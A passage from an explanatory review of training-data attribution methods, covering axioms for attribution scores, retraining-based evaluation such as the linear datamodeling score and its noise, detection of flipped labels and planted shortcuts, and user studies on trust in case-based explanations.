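| Irreducibility | det[S(i → j)] ≥ 0 for any set of training examples | The scores among training examples behave like the similarities between vectors. |

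According to their main theorem, a score satisfies the last five axioms exactly if it has the form

S(i → x) = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

The weight αᵢ is the *global importance* of the training example and is the same for every test input. The *kernel* K measures how similar the example is to the test input, and it always equals the dot product of two feature vectors. Tsai and colleagues call scores of this form *generalized representers*. Efficiency requires the weighted similarities to add up to f(x). If no weights achieve this exactly, Tsai and colleagues choose weights that come as close as possible.

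The theorem needs a correction for negative weights. For a single training example, irreducibility requires S(i → i) ≥ 0, which rules out a negative αᵢ unless the example's similarity to itself is zero. But a score for "cat" needs negative weights, because training examples of dogs should lower it. Applying the irreducibility axiom only to the kernel would avoid this problem.

Many existing methods have this form. For the influence function, αᵢ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output on xᵢ, and the kernel is ⟨∇f(xᵢ), H⁻¹∇f(x)⟩. Representer points use the dot product of the last hidden layer's activations as the kernel. TracIn uses the dot product of output gradients but adds up several kernels, one for each training checkpoint, so Tsai and colleagues treat it as an extension.

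The formula also separates two reasons why an outlier can get the highest score. Its feature vector may be long, which increases K, or the model may fit its label badly, which increases αᵢ. Relative influence removes most of both advantages. The influence of xᵢ on itself is αᵢ²K(xᵢ, xᵢ), and dividing by the square root of this removes the magnitude of αᵢ but keeps its sign. This explains why relative influence returns fewer mislabelled examples, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* also observes for models with a single output.

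The axioms don't determine which kernel or weights to use, and the choice matters a lot in practice. Tsai and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on two-class versions of four datasets. They then removed up to 10% of the training data, starting with the examples that counted most against a prediction, and retrained, which should raise the prediction score. For comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, the average rise was 0.15 with randomly chosen examples, 0.26 with the influence function, 0.37 with representer points and 2.08 with a new method that used output gradients as the kernel and summed the loss derivatives over training. The influence function used only the last layer's parameters for this dataset, which probably explains part of its poor result.

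### A score that satisfies the axioms and explains nothing

None of the three minimal requirements follows from the six axioms. A counterexample is S(i → x) = wᵢ f(x), where f(x) is a probability and the wᵢ are fixed positive weights that add up to 1. With four training examples, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a prediction of 0.9, the scores are 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09.

The scores add up to 0.9, so efficiency holds. No score is zero, so the self-explanation and symmetric-zero axioms hold trivially. The product of the scores around a closed loop is the same in both directions, because both products contain the same weights and predictions. The scores change smoothly if f does. The determinant of the table of scores is positive for one training example and zero for several, since the rows are then multiples of one another. The counterexample therefore satisfies all six axioms.

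But the score ranks the first training example highest for every input and every model. The rankings under a trained and a random model have a correlation of 1, so the score fails the randomization test completely. It also returns an example of the right class or subclass only when the input happens to share that example's class or subclass.

Class agreement can follow from additional assumptions. If the kernel is never negative, and αᵢ is positive for training cats and negative for dogs (as it is when it comes from the loss derivative), then only cats can have a positive score for "cat". As in Grad-Cos, this agreement comes from the labels in the formula.

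Conversely, a metric can do well on the minimal requirements but violate the axioms. Grad-Cos isn't efficient, because its cosines need not add up to the prediction. It isn't continuous either. In a two-class logistic regression, a photograph on the decision boundary has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and its residual switches from (−0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5) when the predicted label changes from cat to dog. A barely visible change to the photograph can therefore reverse the sign of every score. Tsai and colleagues avoid this jump by explaining the output for one class instead of the predicted label.

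A continuous score can pass the class test on both sides of the boundary if the highest-scoring cat and the highest-scoring dog tie on the boundary itself. A user could then see from the scores that the decision was close, which Grad-Cos can hide.

### The Shapley axioms

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. In data attribution, the players are the training examples. A function V(T) gives the value of training on a subset T, for instance the "cat" score for one test image after training on T alone. The Shapley value of an example is the average change in V when it joins the training set, taken over all possible orders in which the examples could join. It is the only division with four properties:

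- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to V for the full training set minus V for the empty one.
- *Symmetry*: two examples that make the same difference to every subset get equal shares.
- *Dummy*: an example that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: the share in the sum of two value functions is the sum of the shares in each.

Tsai and colleagues see their self-explanation axiom as a counterpart of the dummy axiom, but self-explanation only compares scores with other scores, so arbitrary weights can satisfy it. The dummy axiom compares a score with what happens when the model trains on different subsets. Tsai and colleagues also point out that Data Shapley, an earlier application of the Shapley value to training data, measures an example's contribution to the model's overall loss, whereas their axioms concern the prediction for a particular input.

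V determines whether the scores depend on the model. If V(T) is the output of a model trained on T, and that model ignores its training data, every example is a dummy and all the scores are zero. The randomization test then has no ranking to compare, but the result is reasonable because no training example has affected an untrained model. If V(T) is instead the sum of the pixel similarities between the test image and the images in T, the Shapley value of each image is its pixel similarity to the test image. These scores satisfy all four axioms but don't depend on the model.

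Class agreement doesn't follow in either case. The earlier classifier was trained on ten cats on sofas, ten dogs on grass and one dog on a sofa. If V(T) is its "cat" score for a new cat on grass, the Shapley value is about 0.05 for the dog on the sofa, 0.035 for each dog on grass and 0.02 for each cat. The top example again has the wrong label, because under the axioms an example's score depends on its contribution to the result, regardless of its class. Subclass agreement doesn't follow either, since the top example isn't a cat.

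The Shapley value handles redundant examples better than removing them one at a time. By symmetry, fifty nearly identical photographs of a cat get roughly equal shares. They get credit because the Shapley value averages over all orders of adding examples to the training set, including those in which a photograph is added before most of the others.

### Credit for reducing uncertainty

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, published in 2026, proposes to score training examples by how much they reduce the uncertainty about a prediction. To measure uncertainty in an ordinary network, which outputs a single value, the method approximates it with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that also gives each prediction a variance. In this model, two inputs are similar if the dot product of their output gradients is large. The *information loss* from removing a set T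 of training examples is

½ · ln(variance without T / variance with T).

The variance depends on the training inputs, their similarities and an assumed noise level σ², but not on the training labels. Once the network is trained, a photograph of a dog therefore gets the same score whether its label is "dog" or, by mistake, "cat". An influence function would give the mislabelled photograph a large weight because the model fits it badly. The new method counts only the information that a training example provides about the input's surroundings.

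It also accounts for redundancy. Suppose the training set consists of fifty exact copies of the test image, each with a similarity of 1, and σ² = 1. The variance with n copies is then 1/(n + 1). Removing one copy loses ½ · ln(51/50), or about 0.01 units of information. Removing all fifty loses ½ · ln 51, or about 1.97, which is about four times the sum of the losses from removing each copy on its own.

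For a single training example, the score resembles relative influence without the sign, so the method doesn't distinguish examples that support the prediction from examples that count against it. Because of this and the missing labels, the class requirement doesn't follow from the criterion. For example, the most informative training example for a cat may well be a dog.

Finding the set with the greatest information loss is hard, so the paper also uses *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty from training on T alone. This allows examples to be chosen one at a time, with a guarantee of reaching at least 63% of the best possible gain. The first choice is the example with the highest value of

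K(x′, x)² / (σ² + K(x′, x′)).

Vector length can still affect the ranking under this formula, as the similar example and the outlier from the beginning of this section show. With σ² = 1, the similar example scores 0.45 and the outlier 0.04. With σ² = 100, the outlier scores higher, at 0.020 to 0.008. The ranking follows the squared cosine when noise is low and the squared dot product when noise is high. The fastest version of the method leaves out the denominator and always uses the dot product. However, K compares gradients of the output rather than the loss, so a wrong label no longer makes a vector long.

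The paper tests the criterion by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining, and counting how many test inputs the retrained model gets wrong. It removes only examples from the test input's class, because some methods favour that class anyway. The new methods did best on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and TRAK nearly matched them on CIFAR10. A version of the influence function did better on a small language task with the BERT model when few examples were removed.

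The differences were much larger in an experiment with planted examples. The researchers added a small pattern to the corner of 1% of the CIFAR10 training images and gave these images the label of the next class, which taught the network to misclassify any image with the pattern. For test images with the pattern, they counted how many of the 50 relevant planted images were among each score's top 50. The share was 100% for information loss, 98.5% for the cosine of the last hidden layer, 97% for information gain, 6% for the influence function, and about 1%, no better than chance, for Grad-Dot and TRAK.

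Grad-Dot may have failed because its scores depend on the lengths of the gradients. The network had learned the pattern almost perfectly, so the planted images probably had a low loss and short gradients. Badly fitted images unrelated to the pattern could therefore score higher.

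## Experiments in which the true cause is known

The class and subclass tests check whether the top-ranked training example looks suitable. Neither these tests nor an analysis of the formula can show whether that example affected the prediction. To find out, researchers can change the training data, retrain the model, and check whether its output changes as the scores imply. They can also plant a cause, for instance by mislabeling some training images, and check whether the scores identify it.

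These experiments apply a competing standard, under which a score explains a prediction if it predicts what happens when the training data change. Adding a bonus to the scores of training examples with the predicted label guarantees a perfect result on the class test, but it doesn't change what a retrained network does, so the competing standard is harder to meet just by adjusting the formula.

### Removing one example at a time

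*Leave-one-out retraining* is the most direct version. Researchers train the model on all n examples and record its output for the test input, such as the score for "cat". They then retrain with the same settings but without one example, and take the drop in the output as that example's effect. Repeating this for every example takes n further training runs, or 50,000 for the full CIFAR10 training set. The retrained models can be reused for every test input, so explaining more predictions takes little extra computation.

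In the earlier linear classifier of cats and dogs, each training example of a cat on a sofa has an effect of 0.005 on the "cat" score of a new cat on grass. The effect is 0.014 for each dog on grass and 0.032 for the dog on the sofa.

The method assigns almost no relevance to each of fifty nearly identical photographs, even if the network learned its answer from them. Deleting larger groups can reveal their shared effect, but only if a group happens to contain most of the photographs.

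### Predicting the output of models trained on half the data

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random subsets instead of single deletions. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trace it to a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues and describe it as standard practice for evaluating attribution methods. For one test input, the procedure is:

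1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, typically each half the size of the full set.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs for the test input.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the training examples in it.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs across the subsets.

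The LDS is the average of this correlation over many test inputs. Unlike in the randomization test, a high correlation is good.

For the linear classifier from the earlier example, the table shows five subsets of ten animals each. The scores are the leave-one-out effects, and the test input is the new cat on grass.

| Subset | Cats on sofas | Dogs on grass | Dog on sofa | Sum of scores | "Cat" score after retraining |
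|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.416 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.437 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.112 | 0.474 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.470 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.493 |

The sums greatly underestimate the retrained scores, but the correlation depends only on their order. The subsets have the same order in both columns (A, B, D, C, E), so the correlation is 1.

Other scoring rules do worse on the same five subsets. The next table includes a rule that scores every cat 1 and every dog 0, the simplest way to pass the class test.

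| Scoring rule | Cat on sofa | Dog on grass | Dog on sofa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 1.00 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Same label | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

Of the four, only the same-label rule returns a cat, and it has by far the worst correlation. Every subset contains ten animals, so each extra cat replaces a dog, and in this data set a dog contributes more to the "cat" score than a cat does. Grad-Cos returns a dog on grass. In this encoding, that dog's input and target are the exact opposites of those of a cat on grass, so training on either animal changes the weights in the same way.

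The example shows that the two standards can rank the same rules in opposite orders, even when training involves no randomness and we know every effect exactly. But a classifier with two weights is weak evidence about real networks. With ten large classes, having more cats in the training set probably does raise the "cat" score, which would give the same-label rule a positive LDS.

They also measure different parts of the ranking. The class test depends only on the top example, while the LDS adds up thousands of scores, so replacing the top example would hardly change it. A metric could therefore have an excellent LDS and still rank a poor example first, or the reverse.

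### Whether the winner of the class test wins here too

Grad-Cos did best on the class test, and the influence function did about as badly as random choice on several networks. Influence functions look considerably better on the LDS. Vary and colleagues calculated them with EK-FAC, an approximation that makes the curvature matrix manageable for large networks. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, averaging the scores from ten models gave an LDS of 0.464. So this method can predict a substantial part of what happens when the training data change, even though related methods failed the class test.

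Their comparison also covers TRAK, TracIn and SOURCE, a method that approximates the course of training in segments. It leaves out Grad-Cos, so it doesn't show how Grad-Cos would perform by this standard. One reason to expect Grad-Cos to do poorly is that it discards the length of the gradient, which partly determines how far an example moves the parameters. This is why, in the small example above, Grad-Cos gives the dog on the sofa the same score as a cat, although its effect is almost seven times as large.

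On the other hand, a few very long gradients can dominate a sum of dot products. If those gradients overstate the examples' real effects, as they may for a network whose loss has no single lowest point, removing the length could improve the prediction. Whether it does probably depends on the network, and retraining is the only way to find out.

### How much the answer changes with the random seed

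The linear classifier always ends up with the same weights, but a neural network doesn't, because its training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Two networks trained on the same images can give noticeably different outputs for the same test photograph, so retraining measures the effect of chance as well as the effect of the data.

Vary and colleagues separated the two by training many networks on each subset. For CIFAR10, they trained ResNet-9 12,000 times, using 300 subsets and 40 seeds per subset. They also fine-tuned two language models, BERT on QNLI (pairs of questions and sentences) and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, each with 400 subsets and 20 seeds per subset.

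Let σ_F² be the variance of the expected output from one subset to another, and σ_ε² the variance between runs on the same subset. Their ratio λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² is the noise-to-signal ratio. Averaging R runs per subset reduces the noise variance to σ_ε²/R, but the remaining noise still makes the actual outputs vary more than the data alone would. It doesn't change how the outputs vary together with the predictions, so the measured correlation is

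true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

The table gives λ for a typical test input. The other rows follow from it.

| | CIFAR10, ResNet-9 | QNLI, BERT | WikiText-2, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-to-signal ratio λ | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Highest expected correlation, 1 run per subset | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Highest expected correlation, 5 runs per subset | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Noise in one run, relative to a typical single example's effect | 207 | 49 | 21 |

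On CIFAR10, a method that predicted the expected outputs perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.48 if researchers trained one network per subset. The noise is probably lower for the language models because they start from fixed pretrained weights, whereas ResNet-9 is trained from scratch.

The last row assumes, for simplicity, that the effects of individual examples add up. The outputs of models trained on random halves of n examples then have a standard deviation √n/2 times that of the individual effects. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, this factor is 112. The noise in a single run is √3.43, or 1.85, times as large as the variation between halves, and therefore about 207 (1.85 × 112) times as large as the standard deviation of the individual effects.

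To tell an effect of that size from zero by leave-one-out retraining, researchers would need about 340,000 runs with the image and as many without it, assuming that training on the full set is equally noisy. Some images matter far more than a typical one and would need fewer runs. But comparing one network trained with an image to one trained without it mostly measures random variation between training runs.

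Noise can also make a good method look poor. If a method's true correlation on CIFAR10 were 0.6, the measured correlation would be 0.28 with one run per subset and 0.46 with five. Comparing results from two papers is therefore risky unless both used the same number of runs per subset.

However, noise doesn't explain every low correlation. For GPT-2, the correlation of 0.464 came from five runs per subset, and correcting for noise would raise it only to about 0.48. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation, so the scores fail to capture most of it.

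### Getting the same answer from fewer runs

The usual remedy for noise is to train more networks per subset. With a fixed budget, this leaves fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less certain. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from the differences between runs on the same subset and subtract it. Suppose the averages of two runs have a variance of 2.7 across subsets, and the differences between runs give a noise variance of 3.4 for a single run. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 1.7, which leaves 1.0 due to the data.

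They prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for N training runs. Their bound for plain averaging shrinks only as fast as 1/N^(1/3), even with the best division of the budget between subsets and seeds. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many with plain averaging. On CIFAR10, the correction with two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over twenty. Two runs per subset were also enough to reproduce the conventional score with five, which reduced the total number of runs by a factor of two to five.

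The number of subsets introduces another bias. With M subsets, the expected Spearman correlation differs from the true one ρ by

3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1),

where τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that both columns put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If τ is 0.33 and ρ is 0.48, four subsets give 0.39 on average, and 100 subsets give 0.48. Since τ can also be estimated from the data, this bias is easy to remove. For TRAK on CIFAR10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary score from 96. Four subsets were enough for a typical error of 3.2%, measured against the result from all 300.

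That last figure applies to the average over 2,000 test images. For a single image, the correlation over four subsets can take only eleven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and chance largely determines which. Comparing attribution methods with the LDS can therefore take little compute, but checking a single explanation takes more.

### One network or many

The LDS concerns how networks trained in a certain way tend to behave, so Yolcu and colleagues class TRAK as a method that explains a learning algorithm rather than a single trained model.

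Attribution methods are noisy too, because their scores depend on the network used and often on random approximations. Averaging the scores from several networks reduces this noise and raises the LDS. In most cases, Vary and colleagues could forecast the increase from as few as two networks. But averaging also removes what is peculiar to any single network. If one classifier relied on the animal's face and nine others on the sofa, the averaged scores would mostly explain predictions based on the sofa. They could predict the average effect of retraining very well and still be wrong about the classifier the user is examining.

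The output usually measured in these experiments creates another mismatch. For image classifiers, Vary and colleagues measure how strongly the network favours the *correct* class, whereas Hanawa and colleagues explain the *predicted* class. If the network labels a fox "cat", the LDS therefore checks whether the scores predict changes in the support for "fox" rather than "cat".

### Finding flipped labels

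Researchers can create a known target without thousands of training runs by adding errors to the training data. When they introduced DualView, Yolcu and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 30% of the MNIST training images. They changed only 3% on CIFAR10, because the deeper network was difficult to train with more changed labels. After training, they summed the absolute values of each training image's relevance scores over all test images and sorted the training images by this total. A method scores well on this test if the mislabelled images are near the top.

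The experiments measure success by the area under a curve showing the share of wrong labels found after checking each position in the list. The area is rescaled so that the worst possible order scores 0, the best scores 1 and a random order scores 0.5 on average. Suppose three of ten images have wrong labels and appear in positions 1, 3 and 6. The area is 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best order and 0.20 for the worst, so the score is (0.77 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.81. The score is also the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image comes before a randomly chosen correctly labelled one.

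Finding wrong labels is a good use of an attribution method, but it has little to do with explaining a particular prediction. A training image's total score over all test images mainly reflects its general importance. A metric that ignored the test input and scored each training image by the length of its gradient would find the wrong labels as long as the network fits them badly, but it would do no better than chance on the class test.

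Random scores with a bonus for the predicted label, by contrast, always pass the class test. But if the classes are balanced, the bonuses add up to about the same total for every training image, so the score for finding wrong labels is about 0.5. The two tests thus reward properties that can conflict. Hanawa and colleagues want mislabelled examples kept away from users, but a method must rank them at the top of the list to do well on the mislabelling test.

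A metric can still do well on both, since one test sorts by totals over all test images and the other uses the top-ranked example for each input. Wrong labels also become harder to find if the network trains until it has memorised them. The mislabelled examples then have low loss and small gradients, so methods that use only the finished network lose their most useful signal. TracIn may still capture that signal from the early stages of training.

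### Finding a mark that gave the answer away

In another experiment, Yolcu and colleagues planted a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object. They drew a frame around 30% of the birds in CIFAR10 and put a small square in the middle of each. They did the same with 30% of the 2s in MNIST. A network trained on the CIFAR10 images can learn to predict "bird" from the mark.

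The researchers then removed the birds from the test set, marked the remaining images, and kept those that the network labelled "bird". If a marked frog gets this label, the mark is the likely reason. The test requires the highest-scoring training image to be one of the marked birds. This is close to what a good explanation should do, because the researchers know what misled the network and the metric has to identify it for each input separately.

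Marked images make up 3% of the training set, so Yolcu and colleagues give 0.03 as the score of a random method. This baseline is too low for a metric that adds a bonus for training examples with the predicted label. Random scores with this bonus always return a bird, and 30% of the birds carry the mark, so they score 0.30. A method's score is evidence about the shortcut only if it is clearly above 0.30.

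A metric that compares raw pixels could also pass this test. Every marked image has the same frame, and no unmarked image has it, so the pixels of a marked frog may well be closest to those of a marked bird. Running the randomization test as well would detect such a metric.

The mark may not have caused every misclassification in the test, because the network might have mistaken some of the frogs for birds even without it. Researchers could check this by removing the mark and keeping only the images whose predicted label then changes. That would reduce the number of test images, which is already small if the network has largely learned to ignore the mark. With 100 images, a metric whose true success rate is 50% will typically score between 40% and 60%.

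Retraining on random halves would be a poor way to discover this shortcut, even though retraining is supposed to reveal causes. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images of birds, so 1,500 are marked. A random half of the training set contains about 750 marked birds, and between 713 and 787 in 95% of cases. A network can probably learn the shortcut from any of these subsets. Its output for the marked frog would then hardly depend on how many marked birds the subset contains, so finding them would do little to raise a method's LDS. Removing all 1,500 would change the output a lot, but a random half practically never excludes them all.

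This may be why TRAK, which did well when researchers removed examples and retrained the model, found almost none of the images with a planted corner pattern, while the last-layer cosine found nearly all of them. A measure of resemblance can therefore be much better at finding a shared cause than a method designed to predict the effects of retraining.

### All the tests on the same methods

Yolcu and colleagues later developed DualView further in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, which compares nine attribution methods on a wider range of tests. They used a small network on MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 and ResNet-50 on a collection of animal photographs, with 2,000 test images each. Their seven criteria include the class and subclass tests, detection of wrong labels and shortcuts, and the LDS.

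The other two criteria involve retraining on selected examples. *Coreset selection* keeps only the training examples with the highest scores and checks how well a model trained on them performs. *Adversarial data pruning* removes those examples and checks how much worse a model trained on the rest performs. The best examples to select can differ between the two. If the data include fifty nearly identical photographs of a cat, keeping one is enough for a small training set, but removing what the network learned from them requires deleting all fifty.

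The renamed attribution method, DualDA, had the fourth-best average rank on MNIST, the second-best on CIFAR10 and the best on the animal photographs. The method with the best average rank on one data set may therefore not have the best on another. The count of how often DualDA came among the top three is also somewhat flattering, because Yolcu and colleagues choose its main setting separately for each criterion. A user has to choose one setting in advance and may not know which criterion matters most.

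Average ranks also hide the disagreement between the standards. Among nine methods, one that comes first on half of the tests and last on the other half has an average rank of 5, the same as one that always comes fifth. The first method could work very well for showing precedents to users but very badly for predicting the effect of deleting data, so someone choosing a method needs the results for their particular task.

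DualDA connects resemblance with the effect of removal unusually clearly. It replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine. Yolcu and colleagues prove that a training example's contribution to this classifier's output equals the rate at which the output changes when the example gets slightly less weight in training. This holds unless the example lies exactly on the margin, the boundary of the zone in which examples affect the result. The scores therefore have a precise causal meaning for the replacement classifier.

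The result doesn't apply to the original network. The replacement leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, whereas removing an image and retraining the whole network would change them. The theorem also concerns a very small change in weight, and removing an image completely can have a different effect.

DualDA's strongest advantage is its speed. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* reports that it produces explanations up to 11,000 times faster than the most efficient version of influence functions, not counting the preparation each method needs. With preparation included, DualDA was 383 times faster on CIFAR10 for 2,000 test images.

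### Seeing why the marked example matters

Even when a metric finds the marked bird, the user may not understand why it is relevant. The researchers know that the frame is responsible because they put it there, but a user who sees a framed frog next to a framed bird could conclude that the network compared the animals' shapes or the green backgrounds. Yolcu and colleagues point out more generally that a training example can be relevant for several reasons, and that its score doesn't distinguish between them.

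The proposed remedy, XDA, adds a heatmap to each of the two images. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace one training example's contribution to the output back through the network, once to the test image and once to the training image. If the network relied on the mark, both heatmaps should highlight the frame and the square. The test image's heatmaps for all the training examples add up to approximately the ordinary heatmap for the prediction, so each one shows which part of the evidence comes from its training example.

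This makes a shortcut easier to recognise, but the heatmaps describe the original network's earlier layers combined with the replacement classifier's last layer, so they are only as faithful as that replacement. Because they are saliency maps, they also need the same checks for dependence on the model as the maps that prompted the randomization test.

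## Studies of the people who read the explanations

A training example can affect a prediction and still not convince the reader. Hanawa and colleagues justify their class and subclass requirements by predicting how users will react. If a system gives a dog as the reason for the label "cat", they expect users to conclude that the model is wrong, even if the animal is a cat, and to start ignoring the model after enough such explanations.

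This argument holds only if people take an odd example as a sign that the prediction is wrong and avoid models they believe to be wrong. Hanawa and colleagues cite research on *algorithm aversion*, people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human.

### Forecasters who saw an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used real application data to forecast how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

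Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the actual results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

The model forecast clearly better than the participants did. In the admissions task, its forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the results, compared with .16 for the participants' forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 2.49 among people who had seen only its forecasts and 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly reduce participants'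 confidence in themselves.

The pattern also appeared when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and when they chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. In the ranking task, participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

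This is good evidence, since the participants had money at stake and the effect held up in a replication with 1,036 people. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were about as confident in the model as in the human, but most still chose the human. A moderate loss of confidence may therefore be enough to change what people do, which supports Hanawa and colleagues' argument.

Aversion isn't universal, though. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and describes the earlier evidence as mixed. For example, people relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, but these are matters of personal taste.

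### From a wrong forecast to a mismatched example

Dietvorst and his co-authors showed participants the actual result next to each forecast, so participants knew how wrong the model had been. The participants saw no explanations. Hanawa and colleagues are concerned with cases where the prediction is right and only the explanation looks wrong. Dietvorst's experiments support the claim that people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, but they provide no evidence that people take a strange example as a sign that the prediction is wrong.

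Someone who looks at a photo of a cat can see that the label "cat" is right. If the explanation tool justifies that label with a training image of a dog, they might trust the tool less without changing their opinion of the classifier. The example probably matters more when the reader can't easily check the label, as with a chest X-ray.

Participants also had to commit to one set of forecasts for all ten students, whereas someone using a classifier can often accept one label and reject the next. That freedom may make people more tolerant of errors, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If so, letting users correct individual labels might do at least as much as choosing better examples to keep them from ignoring a sound model.

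### Past cases compared with rules

Hanawa and colleagues also cite a more directly relevant experiment to support the claim that similar examples give users more confidence in predictions than a list of contributing features does. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) built a system that predicted the blood-alcohol level of people who had been to a pub. The system used case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem by finding a similar one from the past.

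In one study, 37 participants saw predictions with a past case, with a rule or with no explanation, and judged how convincing they were. The cases scored significantly better than the rules. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, describe the study as the first, as far as they know, to test past cases as explanations on people.

The citation goes slightly beyond this result, because a rule such as "more than eight units in three hours means over the limit" is different from a list of how much each feature contributed. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) also say only that cases are more convincing than rules "in some domains".

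The result is a reason to show people matching cases instead of rules, but it provides little evidence about mismatched cases. The explanation was the case on which the system had based its conclusion, so the case's outcome presumably always agreed with the prediction.

Cummins and Bridge argue that, even among matching cases, a similar but more marginal case can be more convincing than the most similar one. If a friend tells you that you are under the alcohol limit for driving, someone of your size who drank more than you and was still under the limit is stronger evidence than someone who drank the same amount.

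Doyle and co-authors tested this idea by selecting cases closer to the decision boundary. Medical experts preferred such cases for decisions about bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but people did not prefer them in the blood-alcohol task. Doyle and Cunningham report in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* that explanations made the bronchiolitis system more useful to practitioners. Those explanations also included a written justification and an estimate of confidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cases alone.

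### Adding an example from the other class

Some researchers want to show users the examples that the class test rules out. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) argues that, intuitively, the nearest example from another class explains more than the nearest one from the same class. If a system predicts that you are over the alcohol limit for driving, it could show you someone with your profile who drank a similar amount over a longer period and was under the limit, so you would know that the drinking time mattered.

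Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, compared the two approaches in another blood-alcohol experiment. Each of 89 participants saw 12 predictions, with explanations in four formats:

- the most similar past case alone
- that case with a table of similarities and differences
- that case with the same comparison in words
- that case and the most similar case with the opposite outcome

After each prediction, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation was good, whether it was convincing, and whether they expected to trust the system's future decisions.

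The researchers had expected the opposite case to help people judge how far the prediction applied. Instead, it lowered all three ratings compared with the most similar case alone, while the table raised them. The format had a fairly small effect overall. The similarity between the past case and the new one also affected both convincingness and trust.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the class requirement, since an example with a different outcome reduced trust. But participants saw that example beside a matching one, as a comparison. Nobody told them that a person under the limit was the *reason* for the prediction "over the limit", which would be equivalent to the example of the dog and the cat.

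It is also unclear whether the drop in trust was bad. Gates and colleagues chose the 12 cases so that the system would get about half of them wrong, and didn't tell participants which. Each question had two possible answers, so the system was about as accurate as random guessing, and trusting it less was arguably better than trusting it more. Yet participants rated none of the four formats negatively overall, even on the question about future trust. Without a group that saw no explanation, we can't tell whether the examples made participants this lenient.

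A small earlier evaluation is ambiguous in the same way. In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) used 12 people to test a system that added a counterexample when its confidence was low. They concluded that caveats and notes of caution appeared to damage users' confidence, but a caveat on an uncertain prediction is meant to lower the user's confidence. Doyle and co-authors found that the nearest case from the other class had little effect overall but was useful when people already thought the recommendation was wrong, which suggests showing it on request.

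### What practitioners want from training examples

In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about what they need from explanations. All ten worked with machine learning, in fields such as health care, human resources and autonomous driving. Six built models and four used them. None had heard of training-data attribution.

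The users' main difficulty was knowing how far to trust a system. To judge this, a doctor wanted to see training examples similar to the patient's image, which is the use Hanawa and colleagues have in mind. The same doctor complained that heatmaps on lung images didn't explain why the diagnosis was a collapsed lung rather than fluid around the lung. A training image with the same diagnosis wouldn't explain that either, but one with the other diagnosis might. The doctor also had little time to look at explanations. Two users of chatbots in human resources had no particular interest in the training data, although chatbot users were open to examples that would help them ask better questions.

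Developers mentioned mislabelled examples, outliers, and examples close to or far from the decision boundary. They wanted to find faults in the data.

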